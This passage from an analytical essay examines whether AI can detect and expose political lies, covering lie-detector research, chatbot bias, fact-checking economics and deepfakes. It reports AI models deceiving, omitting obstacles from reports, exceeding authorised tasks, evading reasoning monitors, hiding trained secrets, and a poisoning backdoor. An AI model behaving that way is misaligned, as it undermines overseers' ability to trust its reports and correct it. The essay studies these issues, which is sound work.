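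The models in MASK date from early 2025 or before, and later ones are far more capable. Yet in late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's report did not name the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how large the change was.

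OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes the heading "Blocker Deception". According to the company's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

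These findings concern what a model says about its own work, and an AI investigating a minister would have to report on its work too. Suppose it had a million emails to search, lost access to half of them before it could read them, and told the public only that it had found nothing incriminating. Readers would treat the unread emails as evidence of the minister's innocence.

### Finding out what an AI has concluded

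Developers could more easily train an AI to be honest if they could tell when it was being honest. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, explained why it is difficult to tell. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there. The developers want it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" To train it, they show people the camera footage and reward the AI when its answer matches theirs.

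The AI could learn to report where it thinks the diamond is, but it could also learn to predict what a person watching the footage would say.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer if the AI reports its own conclusion | Answer if the AI predicts the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

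Both methods earn the same reward in the first two cases, so no amount of training on those cases would show which method the AI had learned. Adding the third case would make things worse, because the viewer would say that the diamond was there, and an AI that told the truth would lose its reward. In 2022 ARC paid $274,000 in prizes for ideas for solving the problem, but none was a complete solution.

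If developers reward an AI for matching fact-checkers' verdicts, it could fail in the same way whenever a minister has fooled the fact-checkers. A more capable AI would be most useful in those cases.

Another approach is to build a lie detector for the AI. This has an advantage over detecting lies in people, because researchers can record every number a model computes while it answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested four detectors. One was another language model that read the model's written reasoning. Two were probes, small classifiers that look for signs of lying in the model's internal numbers. One probe examined these numbers as the model answered the question "did you lie in the last message?" The fourth detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in how likely it was to answer "yes" to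 each.

To score a detector, the researchers had to know what the model believed. Finding out what the speaker believes is also the main difficulty in research on human liars. It was fairly easy when the researchers instructed a model to lie, because they used trivia questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral instruction and took the correct answer as its belief.

It is harder to tell whether a model is lying when training has taught it to say something false. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it or may produce the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

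The researchers therefore trained 13 models, each with a secret, and discarded training examples in which the model's written reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. Some of these models treated every user as a woman. When a user asked one of them to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine word forms and cited the user's sex in its reasoning as the explanation. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's sex.

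The models' reasoning might only have copied the training examples, so the researchers also set unfamiliar tasks in which the secret would matter. Models with a secret about the user's sex acted on it in 60% or 78% of these cases on average, depending on the version of the underlying model. Other models, which hid their mathematical ability, reasoned about hiding it on 94% of new mathematical questions.

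When researchers instructed 31 models to lie, all four lie detectors tended to be more accurate on the more capable models, with rank correlations between accuracy and capability of 0.41 to 0.71. This suggests that a more capable AI may represent the difference between truth and falsehood more clearly, which would make its lies easier to detect.

The detectors did much worse on the models with trained secrets. Cooney and colleagues averaged each detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 50%. The median score fell from 85% to 52% for one probe, from 81% to 65% for the probe that used the follow-up question, and from 85% to 50% for the detector based on unrelated questions. The language model that read the reasoning still scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected for secrets that appeared in the reasoning. An AI that kept its secret out of its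 written reasoning would be harder to detect.

Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope for detectors plausible, which is that they can contribute to a wider audit of a model. They consider the strong hope, that detectors can support a claim such as "this model does not believe X" with at least 95% confidence, far out of reach. If an AI is as likely to lie as not, and a detector is right 65% of the time about both lies and honest answers, an answer that the detector labels honest still has a 35% chance of being a lie. To reduce that chance to 5%, the detector would have to be right 95% of the time.

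Better detectors would not remove every doubt, because researchers can test a detector only on lies they have already identified by other means, which leaves out any lies that no method can find. Cooney and colleagues also didn't train any model to beat the detectors, and they measured how detection improves with capability only on lies that a model had been told to tell.

Detectors can also respond to the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and many failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. In another test, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, to show whether a probe tracked truth or obedience to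 the instruction. All eight failed at least one of three such tests. The researchers then trained a new probe that passed all three, so better training data can help. But a party could tell its chatbot to play a loyal spokesman, and most existing probes would be a poor check on what it said in that role.

### The people who control the system

A company usually gives its chatbot a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation begins. In February 2025 users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without permission, and the company started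 publishing its prompts. In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon began praising Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction.

An owner's views can also influence an AI's answers without an instruction. Later that month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when people asked the model for its opinion, it looked for what the company or Musk had said. But an owner's control is imprecise. Grok has rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, although Musk has spent heavily on Republican campaigns.

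xAI's model writes Musk's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which provides much more text to examine. When it opened in October 2025, Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of its roughly 885,000 articles with Wikipedia's. Much of the text closely followed Wikipedia, but articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more than others. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles never cited it.

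Wikipedia's editors wrote that list of unreliable sources, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikipedia's parent organisation, though he did the research independently. But reliability scores from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the political slant of 1,614 American politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. It uses a classifier to estimate from each sentence whether the writer supports conservatives or liberals. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia's sentence also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier rated about nine in ten Republicans' biographies as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with about half of Democrats'.

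Koch and Posztos found that the politicians' voting records in Congress explained this pattern better than favouritism towards Republicans did. Politicians with more conservative records had more conservative biographies, and this relationship was about twice as strong on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians therefore read as more liberal than Wikipedia's. The researchers suggest that the model may write about each politician as his or her supporters would. They also compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political organisation had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similar races where it hadn't. They found no clear difference in slant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

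The classifier can't distinguish a sentence that takes a politician's side from one that only describes his position. Neither study measured how often the two encyclopedias were wrong. Still, a biography that uses the language of a politician's supporters could leave out or play down his lies even if every sentence in it were accurate.

Governments can control what an AI says more completely than its owner can, because they can impose the same rule on every company. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from 2024 tells developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, test the model on a random sample of at least 300 of them, and make sure it refuses at least 95% of the sample. DeepSeek's chatbot accordingly declines to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.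 In July 2025, after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, a Turkish court blocked some of its posts. A government could use the same power to block posts that expose lies.

In the same month, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, a truth-seeking model gives accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The order also lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as examples of what makes models unreliable, and critics said the government was presenting one side of a political argument as the truth. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that companies seeking government contracts might carry the resulting biases into the products everyone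 uses.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, defended the order as a light touch. It covers only what the government buys, and it lets a company comply partly by disclosing its instructions to the model. Disclosure would be useful. It would have let outsiders read the line about Musk and Trump as soon as xAI added it. But the government would still judge whether a model was truth-seeking enough to buy, even though such a model should expose some of the government's own falsehoods.

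### Standards for truthful AI

Evans and colleagues proposed a more independent arrangement in 2021. One kind of institution would certify AI systems by testing their truthfulness before and after release, and another would rule on individual statements that people challenged. An industry could run these bodies itself, or a government could set the standards by law. To meet the standards, developers could train models on carefully selected text, connect them to trusted sources and reward answers that people had checked. The bodies would look for negligent falsehoods, so they wouldn't have to establish what a system believed, and they could raise the standards as AI improved.

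Under this system, someone could challenge a chatbot that repeated the minister's burglary figure after the statistics office had corrected it. The adjudicators would ask whether an AI of its time should have found the correction. They wouldn't need to show that the chatbot's owner had told it to protect the minister.

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture such institutions and use them for propaganda or censorship. A government might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, who would rule that the old burglary figure was true. The mistake could outlast that government if later adjudicators followed the ruling as a precedent, or consulted AI systems that had passed the test because their answers matched the ruling. The researchers also worry that rules for AI could spread to human speech.

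They suggest letting an AI state almost any view as long as it adds a suitable warning, such as that the official adjudicators would probably consider the statement false. An AI that found a burglary miscount could then still report it. They also want rulings to rest on outside evidence rather than precedent, so that new evidence can overturn them. Having several evaluation bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but would raise the chance that someone captures at least one. The researchers therefore also consider decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

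### When competing systems would expose a bias

One reply to all these worries is that if there are several AIs, only one has to be honest. If one company's chatbot leaves out facts to protect the minister, a rival's can report them. Suppose four companies each have a 30% chance of suppressing a particular finding. If they decide independently, the chance that all four suppress it is less than 1%. If a single government order decides for all four, the chance stays at 30%. Competition therefore protects well against an owner with a political cause, but poorly against a government that can regulate every system its citizens use.

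Rival systems may also share mistakes without anyone ordering them to. Developers train them on much of the same text, and the systems can cite one another's work. Koch and Posztos report that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. If three chatbots repeat a claim from one Grokipedia article, their agreement is almost no extra evidence that the claim is true.

Competition rewards honesty only if customers notice and prefer it. Evans and colleagues compare AI falsehoods to corruption, which remains common in many countries even though customers would presumably rather deal with companies that aren't corrupt. People can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't detect, and Cheng's results suggest that many would choose a chatbot that flatters them. Each party's supporters might then settle on a chatbot that agrees with them and never see what the other party's chatbot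 says.

Rivals are most likely to expose a bias when it produces a specific claim that people can check. If two chatbots give different totals for burglary, a journalist can check the statistics office's table to see which is wrong. Users quickly noticed Grok's strange remarks about South Africa because they appeared in conversations about other things. A slant in emphasis is much harder to expose. Koch and Posztos had to analyse more than a thousand biographies to measure Grokipedia's slant, and they could show only that Grokipedia differed from Wikipedia, not which was fairer.

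## How liars would adapt

Politicians who know that an AI is checking them can change their behaviour and use AI themselves. How much effort they put into this would depend on how much they gain from lying.

Suppose a speaker gains G from a lie if nobody exposes it and loses L if somebody does, and the probability of exposure is d. On average the lie is worth (1 − d)G − dL, so lying pays when

d < G / (G + L)

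A minister who could win an election with a lie, and would face only a week of embarrassment if it were exposed, might have a gain of G = 3 and a loss of L = 1. He gains on average by lying as long as the chance of exposure is below 75%. For an official who would gain a little and could lose her career, with G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. If exposure would do the speaker no harm, the speaker gains on average by lying whenever the chance of exposure is below 100%, so even a nearly perfect AI would not be a deterrent.

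False accusations weaken the deterrent. If the AI wrongly accuses truthful speakers with probability f, and they also lose L, the threshold rises to (G + fL)/(G + L). At f = 20%, the official's threshold goes from 10% to 28%, because she can now lose L even if she tells the truth.

A liar can also reduce L by having someone else tell the lie. An essay that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, published before the 2024 election discusses candidates who want to claim that real footage of them is fake. A candidate who leaves that claim to an anonymous supporter suffers less if it is exposed as false, but fewer people will notice or believe it.

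### When silence gives the speaker away

Sometimes listeners can learn the truth without detecting any lies. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if speakers can prove their claims, and listeners distrust anyone who doesn't, speakers will reveal even mediocre and bad news.

Suppose a minister has an evaluation of his police-hiring scheme, with a score that is equally likely to be 10, 5 or 0. He can publish the evaluation or say nothing, but he can't alter it, because an AI would notice. Voters judge him by the score they expect. If ministers never published, voters would expect the average, 5, so a minister with a 10 would publish. Silence would then mean a 5 or a 0, an average of 2.5, so a minister with a 5 would publish too. Only a minister with a 0 would still have reason to stay silent, so voters would treat silence as proof of a 0.

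This is a hopeful result, because an AI that could authenticate documents would make more claims provable. But Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if listeners can't tell whether the speaker has any evidence. Suppose three of six ministers never commissioned an evaluation, and the other three have evaluations that score their schemes 10, 5 and 0. The ministers with the 10 and the 5 still publish. The four silent ministers are the one with the 0 and the three without evaluations, whose schemes would score 5 on average. Voters therefore expect a silent minister's scheme to score 3.75, so the minister with the 0 gains by staying silent.

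If only 10% of ministers had no evaluation, silence would be worth just 1.25. A public register of every evaluation a department commissions could therefore do more to expose the bad ones than a cleverer AI could.

Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people with private information revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many listeners did not distrust silence enough unless they got repeated feedback. But voters would misjudge some speakers if they always took silence as a bad sign. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings.

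### Why catching more lies may not help listeners

Most political claims come without proof, so economists have also studied what happens when listeners catch only some lies. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, imagine politicians who always want war and voters who want only good wars. Suppose there are 300 possible wars, 100 good and 200 bad, and voters support a war if it is at least as likely to be good as bad.

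Without lie detection, the politicians do best by saying "this war is good" about all the good wars and 100 of the bad ones. Half of these claims are true, which is just enough for voters to go along. If the politicians lied more often, voters would stop listening.

Now suppose fact-checkers catch 25% of the lies. A claim that survives checking is more believable than before, so the politicians can lie more and still be believed. They lie about 133 of the bad wars, the fact-checkers catch 33 of these lies, and voters still support 100 bad wars. If fact-checkers catch 50%, the politicians lie about all 200, and 100 lies still succeed. Voters begin to benefit only when fact-checkers catch more than 50%. At 80%, voters support 40 bad wars.

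Min and Ederer assume that politicians settle in advance how often they will lie, that voters know this, and that a politician whose lie fails suffers no further harm. The last assumption, which sets L to zero, matters most, because a real penalty would give politicians a reason to lie less as detection improved. The model therefore fits a politician whose reputation no longer suffers when people catch him lying. Min and Ederer mention Donald Trump, whose rate of false claims rose while journalists were checking him more. Their model offers one explanation, though he could have had many other reasons.

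Vague language makes the result worse for voters. The politicians can say "this war could be good or bad" about all 100 good wars and 100 of the bad ones, and admit that the other 100 are bad. Half of the vague statements are about good wars, so voters go along as before. Nobody has lied, so even a perfect lie detector would be useless. Min and Ederer prove that detection is equally useless, even without vague statements, when there are three or more possible states of the world instead of two.

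Better lie detection can even harm voters if politicians can only partly commit to a policy about lying. Voters who were better off ignoring politicians' claims may start acting on the unflagged ones, because detection makes those claims just credible enough. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) similarly finds that deceivers sometimes benefit from highly accurate detectors.

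Other models are more encouraging. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas found, according to Min and Ederer, that detection reduces lying when speakers can't commit to anything in advance. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that when a speaker and a listener partly want the same thing, completely honest communication is possible even if the listener catches fewer than half of all lies.

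Here, too, more detection is not always better. If speakers have to make precise claims, complete honesty is possible when detection is perfect or in a middle range, but not when it is nearly perfect. A listener who catches a lie still doesn't know the truth, so a speaker may lie in order to be caught if he prefers how she treats liars to how she would respond to the truth. Allowing vague statements removes this problem in Balbuzanov's model but makes detection useless in Min and Ederer's.

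The effect therefore depends heavily on whether the speaker's interests overlap with the audience's. A minister warning people about a flood mostly wants what they want, and an AI that caught some of his exaggerations could make his warnings more believable. The more pessimistic model better fits a minister denying a bribe, because he wants the opposite of what voters want.

Penalties that grow with the size of the lie don't guarantee honesty. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik finds that speakers with low true values each make a different claim, so the audience can work out the truth, but those with high true values make the same claims, so the audience can't tell them apart.

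### What politicians say instead of lying

Italian politicians have responded to fact-checking partly by becoming vaguer. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, followed 55 members of parliament for sixteen weeks in 2021, working with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose a politician who had said something incorrect the week before, and then one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement on the Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. The researchers also ran online ads for each fact-check in the area around the parliament building, so that other politicians would know they could be next.

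The ten fact-checked politicians then made fewer incorrect statements, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because the researchers chose people who had just made a mistake. But eligible politicians who were not chosen improved less than half as much. Among the fact-checked politicians, those who had already received a bad fact-check in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the rest, which suggests that the politicians were not simply learning to correct innocent errors.

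The politicians made fewer statements, and a larger share of them were unverifiable, but they did not make more correct ones. Mattozzi and colleagues confirmed the pattern in two other samples. Across all three samples, politicians made 62,918 statements, of which only 2,257 were verifiable and 448 were incorrect. An AI that checked every verifiable claim perfectly would have left 96% of the statements unchecked.

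This is evidence that fact-checking reduces falsehoods, partly because politicians make fewer checkable statements. The study can't show what would happen if an AI checked every statement every day, because each fact-checked politician received only one fact-check.

Outside politics, people also seem to prefer evading to lying directly, especially if they can tell a partial truth, as Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) found in an experiment reported in *Deceptive Communication*.

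Partial truths are easy to find. Suppose there are ten independent measures of crime, and each is as likely to improve as to get worse. The chance that none improves is 1 in 1,024, so a minister can almost always announce a true improvement. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives a commercial example, a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. An AI could respond by publishing all ten measures whenever a minister quotes one. This would work well for public statistics, but not for figures that only the minister has.

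AI could also help a campaign choose a different true fact to show each voter. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that this can benefit voters as well as campaigners, since voters may hear more about what matters to them. The outcome depends partly on whether campaigns compete and whether voters know that the campaigns are choosing facts for them.

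Implication is harder to deal with. A candidate who says "people are asking where my opponent got his money" has made a true statement if anybody is asking. Researchers could ask a sample of listeners what they now believe about the opponent and compare their answers with the evidence. This could show that the statement misled people, but the candidate could still deny that he meant it to.

Flooding works without persuading anyone of a particular falsehood. If fact-checkers can examine 50 claims a day and a campaign makes 1,000, they will miss at least 95% of them. AI would let them check far more, but voters still couldn't read 1,000 corrections. The extra claims don't have to be false. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly to praise the country and change the subject rather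 than argue with critics. The LessWrong essay on secrecy predicted a similar competition for attention.

Finally, politicians can keep less on record. In January 2024 Scotland's former first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, told Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that she had deleted her WhatsApp messages from the pandemic, though she said that anything relevant was in the official record. Her explanation may be correct, but nobody can check it against the deleted messages. As AI makes it easier to search old messages, officials have more reason to delete them or to talk in person. Courts sometimes discourage deletion by letting jurors assume that destroyed evidence would have hurt the case of whoever destroyed it. In Dye's terms, everyone knows that the evidence existed, so its absence counts against whoever was supposed to keep it.

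### Fake recordings and planted articles

A liar can also fabricate evidence. If he denies meeting a donor, he could release a fake video that shows him at home that evening. According to the Brennan Center's essay, deepfake detectors were well over 90% accurate on collections of known fakes, but did worse on fakes made with new techniques. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' scores were about 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

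General-purpose chatbots were much worse. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested three of them on videos made with OpenAI's Sora, with the visible watermark removed. Grok failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Many people would use these chatbots to check a video, although they were not designed as forensic tools.

A public detector can also help the forger. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes. If the forger makes 50 versions of his video and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 99.5%. He can test them all in private and publish one that passed. Passing the detector would then be almost worthless as evidence that the video is real, even though the detector did well in its developer's tests. In practice, versions of the same video will tend to fail together, so he might need more attempts.

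Liars can plant written evidence as well. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspect the network partly targets chatbots and search engines. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods in 33% of its tests.

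Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure later that year. In their tests, chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning. NewsGuard had based its questions on falsehoods that the network was spreading, while Alyukov and colleagues argued that the sites mainly appear in answers to obscure questions that few reliable sources discuss. Both results could be right. A chatbot asked about a false claim concerning a famous minister would also find thousands of other articles about the minister, but if the claim concerned a local councillor, it might find nothing else.

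The BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily someone can fill such a gap. In February 2026 he wrote on his own website that he was among the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, though Claude did not repeat it. A chatbot could avoid this mistake by relying only on established outlets, but it would then ignore a whistleblower who published a true accusation on a new site.

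Planted text can affect training too. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Triggering gibberish is much simpler than making a model conclude that a minister is innocent, so the result shows only that a larger model doesn't necessarily require more poisoned documents.

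An AI that recognised a hundred planted articles as copies would count them as one source. But a propagandist can now have another AI write each article differently and give each site its own history. The investigating AI would then have to find the common origin through other evidence, such as who registered the sites or when the articles appeared.

### Calling real evidence fake

Liars can also benefit from fakes without making any. When the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend." The Brennan Center's essay gives the example of an Indian politician who said in 2023 that embarrassing audio clips of him were AI-generated, although researchers concluded that at least one was authentic. In another of its examples, lawyers for Tesla argued that a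 court shouldn't rely on Elon Musk's recorded remarks about self-driving cars because they could be deepfakes.

The dividend works even when voters reason well. Suppose a recording of a minister with a donor would surface 20% of the time if they had met. When fakes are hard to make, one might surface 0.1% of the time if they hadn't. A recording is then 200 times as likely to surface if they met, so a voter who started at even odds should be 99.5% sure that they did. If fakes become so easy to make that one would surface 5% of the time, the ratio falls to 4 and the voter should be only 80% sure, even if the recording is genuine.

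Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Some responses appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and others blamed the politician's opponents. Both worked better than apologising or staying silent. They increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal in text, but were largely ineffective when participants had seen video.

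That result is encouraging for people who have video evidence, but the experiments took place before anyone could make realistic video by typing a sentence. People may have trusted video because it was still hard to fake. The Brennan Center's essay also points out that denials may work best for politicians with good reputations, who have the most to lose from a damaging recording.

Warning the public about fakes can make the problem worse if it teaches people to doubt everything. Methods that prove a recording genuine, such as digital signatures added by cameras, do more than general warnings to help people tell real from fake. They also make it harder for liars to dismiss real recordings, because a politician who calls a signed recording fake has to explain how it got the signature.

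### Whether liars or investigators gain more

If both sides have good AI, a liar can use his own to test lies before telling them. Suppose a minister is considering 100 lies and the public's AI would expose 80 of them. With G = 3 and L = 1, he wouldn't tell one at random, since 80% is above his threshold of 75%. Now suppose his own AI correctly predicts for 90% of the lies whether the public's AI would expose them. It would clear 26 lies, of which 18 would go unexposed and 8 would be exposed. Each of the 26 would then have only a 31% chance of exposure, which is low enough for the minister to lie but still too high for the official with the 10% threshold.

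The public's AI would seem to perform poorly in this case because it would expose fewer than a third of the lies he told. But it would also have kept him from telling the other 74. Counting only the lies that an AI catches would understate its value because it leaves out the lies the AI deters. Its value would be overstated if it were tested only on lies from people who had never seen it.

Developers could make rehearsal harder by keeping the AI secret, but the public would then find it harder to check the AI's verdicts. It would be better for the AI to rely on evidence that the liar can't see or change, such as testimony from a witness he doesn't know about, because he can't rehearse against it.

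Control of the records also matters more than skill at forging them. In the earlier example, a minister with a 90% chance of making each record fit his story had about a 0.5% chance of making all fifty independent records fit. If better AI raised his chance on each record to 99%, his overall chance would rise to 61%, and investigators would need more than 500 records to bring it back down to 0.5%. But if one of the fifty is a signed photograph on a stranger's phone that contradicts his story, and he can neither alter nor discredit it, his story will fail however well he forges the other 49.

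Investigators also have more time. A liar can't improve a speech or a fake video after publishing it, while the tools for examining it keep getting better. A politician who cares about his reputation in ten years has to expect that future AI will study what he says now, but one who only needs to win this week's election can ignore that. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-Western party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Fact-checkers soon challenged it, but his party lost, and nobody has been able to establish whether the recording made a difference.

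## Whether people would believe the AI

Suppose an AI concludes that a minister lied about burglary and says so publicly. The minister's party has its own AI, which replies that he told the truth. Most of his voters can't redo the analysis, so they have to decide which system to believe. If they believe the party's AI, the first AI has detected the lie without exposing it.

People have had the same problem with human experts. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

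### How a novice can choose between experts

Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because much of it rests on statements that only experts can assess. Goldman suggests that they look instead at how each expert handles objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other often has no answer, the first probably knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. An AI's fluency would be almost no evidence that it is right, because a capable model writes fluently for either side. Even having the better answers would be little evidence if one AI were much more capable than the other. And when two copies of the same model debated in Carro and colleagues' experiments, many people still believed the false statement afterward.

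Agreement among experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and the novice learns that expert Y believes it too. Y's opinion adds evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's followers fail this test because they believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to his opinion. AI systems that learned from the same text may partly fail it too. Suppose a chatbot labels 90% of false claims and 10% of true claims as false, so a verdict of "false" has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a second, independent chatbot with the same record agreed, the combined ratio would be 81. But if the second agrees with 98% of the first's correct "false" verdicts and 70% of its mistaken ones, the combined ratio is only 12.6.

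Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that opinions can sometimes add evidence even when they aren't independent. He argues that Goldman's formal proof to the contrary depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion can be informative in some cases. If a newspaper tests ten AI systems and then always repeats the verdicts of the best one, its choice is evidence that this system is reliable, but its agreement with any particular verdict adds no further evidence.

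Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because a degree shows that other experts approved of someone's knowledge and methods. Test results and certificates could show similar approval of an AI, but voters would have to trust the testers. If the AI were far more capable than any person, the testers might be unable to grade its hardest answers.

Interests are easier for a novice to assess. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can see why that matters without understanding the drugs. Voters can similarly ask who owns an AI, and researchers can test whether it favours the owner's side. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for using AI to help people work out what to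 trust, suggests "flip tests". A tester could give the AI the same invented speech and evidence twice, changing only the speaker's party. If the verdict changed, voters would know that the AI was biased without understanding the evidence.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because time can turn a question for experts into one that anybody can answer. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't judge this now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. An AI could earn trust the same way, by making forecasts that come true or accusations that leaked documents later confirm. But a good record on one kind of question is weaker evidence about another. An AI that has predicted a hundred elections correctly has not shown that it can tell what a minister believed, or that it would accuse its owner's friends.

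### Whether AI fact-checks change beliefs

Most people don't go through a list like Goldman's before believing a chatbot. An early experiment suggested that an AI's fact-checks would not help them much (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). The 2,159 American participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some had to read a fact-check from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, and others read fact-checks by people. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

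ChatGPT recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. The researchers scored people's judgement as the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks improved this score by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's made no significant difference. But belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT had called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure.

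These participants paid some attention to the AI, since they followed some of its mistakes. The human fact-checks worked mainly by persuading people that true headlines were true, and ChatGPT was worst at this. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the weaknesses of a 2023 model that couldn't search the web than of whether people would believe a better one.

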